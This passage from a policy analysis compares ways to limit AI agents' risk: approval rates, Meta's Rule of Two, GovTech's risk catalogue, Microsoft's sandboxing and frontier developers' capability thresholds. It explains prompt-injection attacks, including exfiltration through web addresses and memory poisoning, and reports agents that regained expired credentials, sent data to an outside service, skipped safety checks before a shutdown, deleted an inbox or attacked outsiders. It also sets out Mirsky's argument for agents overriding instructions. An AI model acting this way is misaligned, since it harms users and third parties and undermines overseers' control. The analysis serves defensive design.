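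Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. This is some evidence of the self-knowledge Mirsky looks for, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

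Among the customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share with a person involved is probably below 73%, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The 0.8% average is weighted heavily toward software work, which made up nearly half the calls and is usually easy to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, so an email assistant would have a far higher share. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

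### Whether approvers really check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Measuring *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without reading them, requires planted errors of the kind Srivastava calls for.

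Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which has a classifier check actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

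Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six that it missed. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and an engineer protecting a company's live database might read more carefully. Even so, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the Air Force centre's rules assume that people err in at most 10% of safety-critical tasks.

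Users paid more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about preference rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. It has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

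People cannot approve each action when agents operate at large scale. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once inside Anthropic in August. Automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions agents made that month.

Anthropic argued in February that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence that experienced users interrupt more often only partly supports this. They most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the main reasons Anthropic listed.

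Watching an agent and intervening when necessary suits reversible work such as editing code, but the harness still needs to pause for approval before irreversible actions. If it paused only for those, the user of an agent with an average share of irreversible actions would see eight requests in every 1,000 actions, few enough that they might read them. The harness would have to identify irreversible actions correctly, which Feng and colleagues consider a hard problem.

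### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, then picks tools, then decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that nobody should build agents at this highest level.

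Mitchell and colleagues examine how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as people give up control to an agent. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks. But errors compound over many steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak or damage more. At the lower levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around limits that its developers thought sufficient. The researchers see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

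In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They had independent evidence to check, whereas someone reviewing an agent's permission request may have only the request. Human control is therefore a weaker safeguard in many semi-autonomous agents than this example suggests.

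Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error, or that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. Feng and colleagues allow more exceptions: they think level 5 may be justified where a user's involvement makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. OpenAI's experience with its package service shows that a claim that an environment is closed needs strong evidence.

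Mirsky objects to strict obedience at any level. A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car protects its owner by disobeying. Mirsky wants agents to infer what a person is trying to achieve and, when an instruction conflicts with that aim or with safety, to propose an alternative or, if necessary, override the instruction. At level 4, this could mean a warehouse robot breaking through its fence to remove explosives from a fire.

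An agent that wrongly refuses a task usually causes delay, and a person can still do the task. An agent that wrongly exceeds a limit can harm third parties. Mythos 5, for example, had concluded in its own reasoning that its attacks were acceptable. Developers could let an agent refuse on its own judgement but require a person's consent before it exceeds a limit.

How much the proposal would forbid depends on how full autonomy is defined. In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues count any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. In the text, they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent in a secure sandbox. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A coding agent whose user approves every command could be at the top of Mitchell's table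 and near the bottom of Feng's scale, so a ban would have to specify which kind of control people must keep.

### Different risks at the same level

The argument that risk rises with autonomy is most convincing when all other factors stay the same. Across different agents, access can matter more than autonomy. In Anthropic's February study, Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk.

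| Task | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Two kinds of task had the same autonomy score but very different risks. Agents that handled medical records or chemicals scored low on autonomy but fairly high on risk. The scores are a model's rough comparisons, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest cases were tests. Still, a threshold based on autonomy alone would set stricter rules for health checks than for handling chemicals.

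One session can also fit several levels, because the same user can be a collaborator on the plan and little more than an observer of the commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

The level can also change during a task. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users switch levels too. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves three or four sessions running in auto mode but goes back to step-by-step review when Claude comments on other people's code. A certificate states a maximum level, so it could allow for such changes, but only if users can't raise the maximum. A quarter of interactive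 Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A certificate for the default settings would not describe those sessions, and one that covered every setting would have to state a level so high that buyers would learn very little from it.

Auto mode also has no obvious place on the five-level scale. The user no longer approves actions, but a classifier can still block them. Under military control categories, an independent safety mechanism of this kind counts in the system's favor, whereas the Knight levels depend only on what the user does.

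*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids some of these problems by recording autonomy separately from permission to act. Its levels run from A0, where an agent only observes, to A4, where it can delegate limited authority to others. At A2 an agent needs approval before any action with real consequences, and at A3 it can act alone within set limits. A company could let its records agent correct up to 50 addresses a day at A3 but hold it to A2 for deletions. A certificate with a single level for the whole agent would have to list A3, and a reader might conclude that the agent could delete records without approval.

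## Rules based on what an agent can reach

Other schemes base requirements on what an agent can reach rather than how freely it acts. Meta's Agents Rule of Two has only three conditions, which a developer can check in minutes. A framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists dozens of risks and recommends controls for each.

### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

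Meta's rule grew out of advice on preventing data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned people not to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger could email such an agent and ask it to forward its owner's password-reset messages, and the agent might comply. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an agent that can't communicate externally can't send the messages to the stranger.

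Injected text can also make an agent delete files or change settings. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, covers these dangers by widening the last condition. Unless someone supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| A. Processes untrustworthy input | Incoming email, web pages |
| B. Can reach sensitive systems or private data | A user's messages, company secrets, source code, production systems |
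| C. Can change state or communicate externally | Editing or deleting records, sending messages, making web requests |

The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. According to Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), the guideline lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The email assistant that only writes drafts has A and B, so it may work alone. Once it can send messages, it has all three, and Meta's rule requires either human approval of its actions or "another reliable means of validation". The version that sends messages without approval breaks the rule, as does a default OpenClaw installation connected to a real mailbox.

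### Three agents that satisfy the rule

Meta works through three hypothetical agents, each of which gives up a different property.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How it gives up the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B: searches the web and holds the user's private details | The user confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
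| Web research assistant | A and C: reads any page and fills in forms | It runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | B and C: changes a company's production systems | A filter admits only material by trusted authors, and a person reviews anything wrongly blocked |

The travel assistant needs the limit on web addresses because an address can carry data. An injected instruction could tell it to open a page whose address ends in the user's passport number, and the attacker's server would receive the number as soon as the agent requested the page. A tool that appears only to read the web can therefore communicate externally, which a developer could easily miss when checking for property C.

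All three designs have drawbacks. The travel assistant interrupts its user, the research assistant can't read sites that need the user's subscription, and the coding agent can't act on a bug report from a stranger until someone has reviewed it.

An agent may also swap one property for another during a session. For example, it could search the web with A and C, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. The switch must be one-way because any injected text remains in the model's context, and restoring the connection would complete the attack.

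### Limiting damage without detecting the attack

The usual alternative is a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 different versions has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can do better by learning from their failures. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study that tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. In the study, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

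PromptGuard, one of the 12 defenses, let through 26% of fixed attacks but 94% of adaptive ones. Meta recommends using a detector of that name in addition to its rule. That recommendation makes sense only if the rule still works when the detector fails.

The rule still works in that case because it assumes that the attacker will fool the model. A fooled research assistant can send any message, but it has no private data to include, however many times the attacker tries. The developer therefore needs evidence about the harness, not about how well the model resists manipulation.

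That advantage disappears when a developer keeps all three properties and relies on human approval. Anthropic's trial with paid testers showed that people often approve dangerous commands. Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly, and it expects problems with agents that run in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to supervise such agents.

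### Harm that the rule allows

Willison welcomed the rule but soon pointed out a flaw. Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but an agent that combines untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B may act freely because it can't reach anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

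The incidents of 2026 support Willison's objection. AISI's agents had A and C but apparently not B, because they ran in virtual machines, and they still attacked an open-source project. The agent that wrote about Shambaugh also ran on a separate machine with its own accounts. Ayzenberg's clarification doesn't help in these cases, because it concerns the security of the agent's user and the people harmed were outsiders.

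The rule also doesn't prevent accidents. If Yue had let her agent read only messages from trusted colleagues, it would have had only B and C, so the rule would have allowed it to work unsupervised, but it could still have deleted her inbox. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to established security principles such as giving each program the least access it needs.

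The rule doesn't account for severity either. An agent that can add a calendar entry and one that can empty a bank account both have property C. A company following only this rule would supervise both equally, or neither if they lacked one of the other properties. Under the military standard, the difference in possible loss would change how much analysis each agent needed.

### How memory carries one session into the next

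The rule applies to one session at a time. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. With persistent memory, the harness puts some of that text back.

Suppose that on Monday the firm's assistant researches suppliers on the open web without access to company files. It has properties A and C. Text on a malicious page causes it to save a note saying that contracts must be sent to a certain address for checking. On Tuesday the assistant has no web access, but it can open contracts and send email, so it appears to have only B and C. The harness loads Monday's note, and the assistant sends the contracts to the attacker. Each session satisfied the rule, but together they had all three properties.

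Memory can carry private data between sessions too. A session with A and B might save a client's bank details in the agent's notes, and a later session with A and C could read them there and send them out, even without access to the client's file.

A stricter version of the rule would count memory as untrusted input if any session that wrote to it had read untrusted input, and as private data if any such session had handled private data. An assistant with a single shared memory would then soon have A and B in every session, so it could never change or send anything without supervision. A developer could avoid this by keeping separate memories for sessions with different access. Recording who wrote the material behind each note would also help by letting the harness filter notes by author, as Meta's coding agent does with its other sources.

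### GovTech's catalogue of risks and controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out GovTech's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. The framework starts by listing an agent's components and capabilities.

| Element | Items |
|---|---|
| Components | Model, tools, instructions, memory |
| Design | Connections between agents, roles and access controls, monitoring |
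| Cognitive capabilities | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools |
| Interaction capabilities | Conversation, images and audio, official communication, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen, other software interfaces |
| Operational capabilities | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems |

A capability here is a kind of action that the whole system can take without a person, so a developer can remove one by removing a tool. In a capability threshold, the word refers to what the model can do. Khoo and colleagues list capabilities instead of tools because several services can do the same job, such as searching the web, and a single GitHub connection can both read and change code.

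Each risk in the catalogue links one of these elements to a type of failure and the resulting harm. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools may break. The catalogue has separate entries for memory poisoning and for private data leaking from one context into another through memory.

The controls come in three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls as written and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls. Level 2 contains further measures for high-risk systems.

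### One agent from capability to control

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on Researcher, a hypothetical agent that plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning, conversation and internet search. These capabilities, together with Researcher's components and design, make 38 risks from the catalogue relevant. The table traces one of them.

| Step | Result |
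|---|---|
| Capability | Internet search |
| Risk | A malicious website injects instructions |
| Way of failing | Manipulation by an outsider |
| Impact | 4 out of 5, because the harm could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation |
| Likelihood | 5 out of 5, because attackers have done it and need no access to the system |
| Company's thresholds | At least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood |
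| Decision | The company must act on the risk |
| Controls | Filter inputs for attacks, neutralise web content before it enters the prompt, and use a structured search service instead of copying whole pages |

After scoring all 38 risks in this way, the company is left with 10 that need action and 17 controls to adopt or adapt.

All three controls in the table are meant to keep malicious instructions from influencing the model. The first is a kind of filter that adaptive attacks usually beat. None of them limits what Researcher could do after an attack succeeded. Under the Rule of Two, the company would instead check whether Researcher can reach private data and send it out.

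The catalogue works better for accidents. Another hypothetical agent, Vibe Coder, builds simple web apps for people who can't program. It has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need action. One of these risks is that the agent deletes a database without any attacker involved. Khoo and colleagues score the impact at only 3 because the app runs in a test environment, and the likelihood at 4 because similar products have deleted databases.

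But each company chooses its own thresholds. If Vibe Coder's owner raised the minimum impact from 3 to 4, database deletion would drop off the list. Because the method applies the two thresholds separately, it can also exclude much worse risks. Under Researcher's thresholds, a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would not require action. Under the military standard, a low estimate of likelihood never offsets catastrophic severity in software that controls hazardous equipment. A company could apply the same principle by requiring controls for every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

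Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically. The scores for Researcher are judgements about a hypothetical product, so they illustrate the method but don't show whether it makes agents safer.

### Singapore's national framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published national guidance on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework is broader than GovTech's catalogue, also covering who is responsible within an organisation, how to test and monitor agents, and what to tell users. Its description of an agent's components draws partly on GovTech's work. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, reports that the IMDA framework refers readers to GovTech's framework for sample controls.

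Under the guidance, organisations weigh factors that affect how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that this differs from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into fixed risk classes. Access to external systems counts in both assessments, since an agent can leak data to those systems and pick up hostile instructions from them. The guidance treats persistent memory as an added risk for any agent that handles sensitive data. Unlike the Rule of Two, it also considers whether people can reverse the agent's actions.

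IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to prompt instructions, and its advice on OpenClaw applies this preference to approval steps. It also tells organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos turned these factors into thresholds by scoring each type of internal IT request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

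| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with audits every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, faulty connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in tier 1 as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If an impostor gets a password reset, the company can reset it again but can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime. In this tier, the requester confirms the agent's proposal before it acts, but an impostor would confirm their own password reset, as the stranger who wanted Ash to wipe its email confirmed that request. Dayos should probably require an independent identity check for these requests, even though most of them are routine.

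### Enforcement outside the model: Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Withholding a permission from an agent provides no protection if the agent can restore it. Microsoft encountered this problem with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four failures, none involving an attacker, in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026).

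In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credentials expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it, then saved the new credentials for later use. Another time, it had no tool for reading a test screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free online text-recognition service. In a third case, it found a customer's password and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.

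The last failure was of the most damaging kind. The agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, a logging service failed. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with this one. The memory was genuine, so a search for poisoned notes would have found nothing wrong with it.

Microsoft responded by moving its controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the agent writes now runs in a small virtual machine, and the harness runs outside it, so the agent can no longer read or alter the software that restricts it. Microsoft says the virtual machine blocks outgoing connections by default, which would have stopped the screenshot upload.

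Real passwords stay outside the virtual machine as well. When a program inside it needs to log in to GitHub, it receives a meaningless code. A proxy, a separate program that handles outgoing traffic, swaps the code for a real credential only if the request matches the approved destination and operation. Each code works only once, and an attacker who steals one can't use it anywhere else.

For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires approval for any change and doesn't allow it to delete. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes through without approval, based on the action, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine might pass, but a shutdown with two checks missing should go to a person. Because the guard relies on judgement, it can be wrong in ways that a blocked connection can't.

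The agent's access also depends on who is using it. A junior employee's session is limited to that employee's permissions, including which memories it can read or change. This partly closes the gap that memory leaves in the Rule of Two, because someone with few permissions can't plant a note that a senior colleague's session will later follow. The gap remains if the senior colleague's own session reads a malicious log entry and saves it.

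Microsoft is describing its own product, and the article contains no failure rates or results from outside testers. Microsoft's product documentation describes looser restrictions than the article does. The documented default for outgoing connections is "Unrestricted", although Microsoft recommends that setting only for short-term development or tests without sensitive data. According to Microsoft's page on repairs, the run mode that the customer selects determines whether the agent waits for approval. The article and the documentation may describe different versions or parts of the product, but customers should check their own settings before relying on the article.

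The engineers admit they had recently found that the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different route, and that an outside tool could gain new powers after they had approved it. The proxy needs especially careful testing because it handles real credentials and, like the package service in OpenAI's test, is a permitted route out of the sandbox.

### A short rule or a long catalogue

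Checking the Rule of Two takes three yes-or-no answers. GovTech's method requires two scores for each risk, a total of 76 for Researcher and 96 for Vibe Coder, before anyone chooses a control. GovTech suggests that developers fill in standard forms and a central team audits them. A large agency can do this, but the owner of a small firm with one email assistant probably can't.

The three answers require some judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as untrusted. A firm might trust its customer database until it notices that strangers can add text through a web form. Still, two people who disagree about this can settle it by tracing where the text comes from, which is easier than agreeing on whether an impact deserves a 3 or a 4.

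The catalogue covers much more, including agents that gain extra permissions and private data that leaks through memory, both of which resemble failures at Microsoft. But it mostly examines risks one at a time, and Khoo and colleagues say that dangers from combined capabilities may remain after a company has applied all the controls. The Rule of Two was designed to catch these combinations, so a company that has applied every control in the catalogue still has a reason to use the rule.

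The catalogue also places more of the burden on staff, who do most of the work before launch and then have to update it as new attacks appear. The rule takes little staff time but removes features, and users notice their absence every day. The company is therefore constantly tempted to restore the missing property and rely on approvals that nobody reads.

Software could do much of the checking for the short rule. Meta suggests labelling each tool with whichever of the three properties it brings. If the owner of the drafting assistant added a tool for sending email, the harness could detect that the assistant now had all three and require approval for every message. The harness could not distinguish a message with a harmless mistake from one that promised a client a refund the firm couldn't afford. The owner would need something closer to GovTech's catalogue for that, even if it covered only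 the few actions the firm could not undo.

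## Developers' frameworks that set thresholds by model capability

The Rule of Two and GovTech's catalogue apply to a finished agent, whichever model it runs on, while the companies that build the most capable models set thresholds for the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous things a model might become able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company should do once a model can do one of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that most use capability thresholds.

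These frameworks are about catastrophes. OpenAI's defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The deletion of Yue's inbox and the post attacking Shambaugh both fall far below that threshold.

### How the three frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each area. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

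The evidence comes from automated tests and deeper investigations by experts. Testers try to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses and the best harness available. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the framework came out, welcomed some of the planned safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

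Anthropic's policy used to work in much the same way. Its first version, from 2023, set required safeguards for each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February, dropped that general promise but kept a narrower one to delay development if Anthropic leads its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

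The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, presents the safeguards for each threshold as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own duties are mainly to publish a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, in which it argues for its estimate of the danger. Outsiders may review these reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions.

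Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticizes Anthropic for the lost promise and for including no binding rules on internal use in the separate framework it wrote to comply with new laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his criticism and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defends both choices as necessary for flexibility. A flexible policy lets Anthropic respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic has broken it.

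Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Early-warning tests are meant to identify models that are approaching a level. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve it before Google can deploy the model widely. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

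The table shows how far the features of an agent's configuration affect what each framework requires.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and access | Access to sensitive systems is part of the misalignment threshold | Testers use the best available tools, and a major new feature can require a new review | Testers add the kind of harness that users are likely to build |
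| Autonomy | Part of the misalignment threshold | Part of the "Critical" cyber threshold | Part of the thresholds for automating AI research |
| Persistent memory | No threshold of its own | No threshold of its own | No threshold of its own |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover unreleased models | Covers important agents used only by staff | Large-scale internal use can require a safety case |

Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to a rule about configurations. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The same model could therefore meet the threshold or not, depending on what Anthropic's staff let it do. Google DeepMind (2025) took a step in this direction by extending its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI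 research.

These frameworks mostly use tools to measure how capable a model is. If a developer's testers give the model a shell and it does nothing catastrophic, the model stays below the threshold. If a customer later gives a shell to an email assistant running on that model, this doesn't trigger any further requirements under the framework.

### The first "Critical" rating

OpenAI's cyber rating shows how a developer can act on a threshold as its models approach it. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that OpenAI was preparing for each new model as though it might be rated High. Its models' scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

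On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent tests, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*. The critic who reviewed the framework in April 2025 had thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high", but Astra reached it less than 17 months later.

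The rating means that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could discover flaws that nobody yet knows about in a wide range of well-protected systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. OpenAI assumed that someone could give Astra those tools, and did not need to show that any particular customer would.

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required the company to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore had to define much of the required assurance when it already had a model that might qualify as Critical. Any threshold that comes without a standard of evidence has this weakness, because the people who later set the standard know which product has to meet it.

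To prepare Astra for release, OpenAI trained it to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Whether or not it released the model, OpenAI had to put Astra through an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it.

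A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement but wouldn't be enough alone, because an attacker can keep trying, as with prompt injection filters. OpenAI can restrict an account after a few attempts, and other safeguards may block a request that the model accepts. The safety of the released model therefore depends on how well all these safeguards work together, which the Critical rating doesn't measure.

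### What the British test of December 2026 showed

AISI provided independent evidence on 1 December. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had gone through a security design review. Many cyber ranges contain a planted weakness, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so an agent had to find its own way through.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If the runs were independent, the true success rate on this network is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) and at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11), each with 95% confidence. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

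Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI thinks the two Astra models' success in solving Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

The test's conditions limit what it shows about deployment. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as it had in July, so the result describes what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards, or after stealing the model and running it without them. It doesn't measure how often a customer of the released product could manage the same attack.

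AISI's range also had no active defenders. In a real company, someone might notice the intrusion and cut the agent off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of Irregular's network attack simulations but only 52% of its evasion exercises, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. These figures suggest that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, even though it was much better at breaking in on AISI's range.

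A mistake in the set-up gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. The test is therefore good evidence that the models could move through a hardened network from that starting point, but weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside.

The definition of Critical also refers to many well-protected systems, whereas Zero Energy is a single network. Irregular judged GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on its fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, but they show that "well-protected" has no fixed meaning and that a tester could move a model across the threshold by choosing different targets.

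*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. An attacker with a comparable open model might face no safeguards, and many companies have nobody watching their network at night.

For a business deciding whether its email assistant may run on GPT-6.2 Astra, the test shows that if the assistant had a shell and lost its safeguards, weak internal security would be unlikely to stop it. The test does not estimate how likely the assistant is to attack anything while answering email.

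### When low risk depends on limited capability

Developers can also use a capability threshold to argue that a model is safe. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much whether it would try to. Anthropic's latest case for low risk depends heavily on this argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considered misalignment less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of the models than through its own use. It rated the overall risk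 "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that the previous report rated it "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

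The review was fairly light. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Their agreement is real evidence that the models of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It can't simply be carried over to later models, because the reason for it weakens with every improvement. A simple calculation shows how quickly the burden of proof can grow. For one opportunity to cause serious harm, write

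P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

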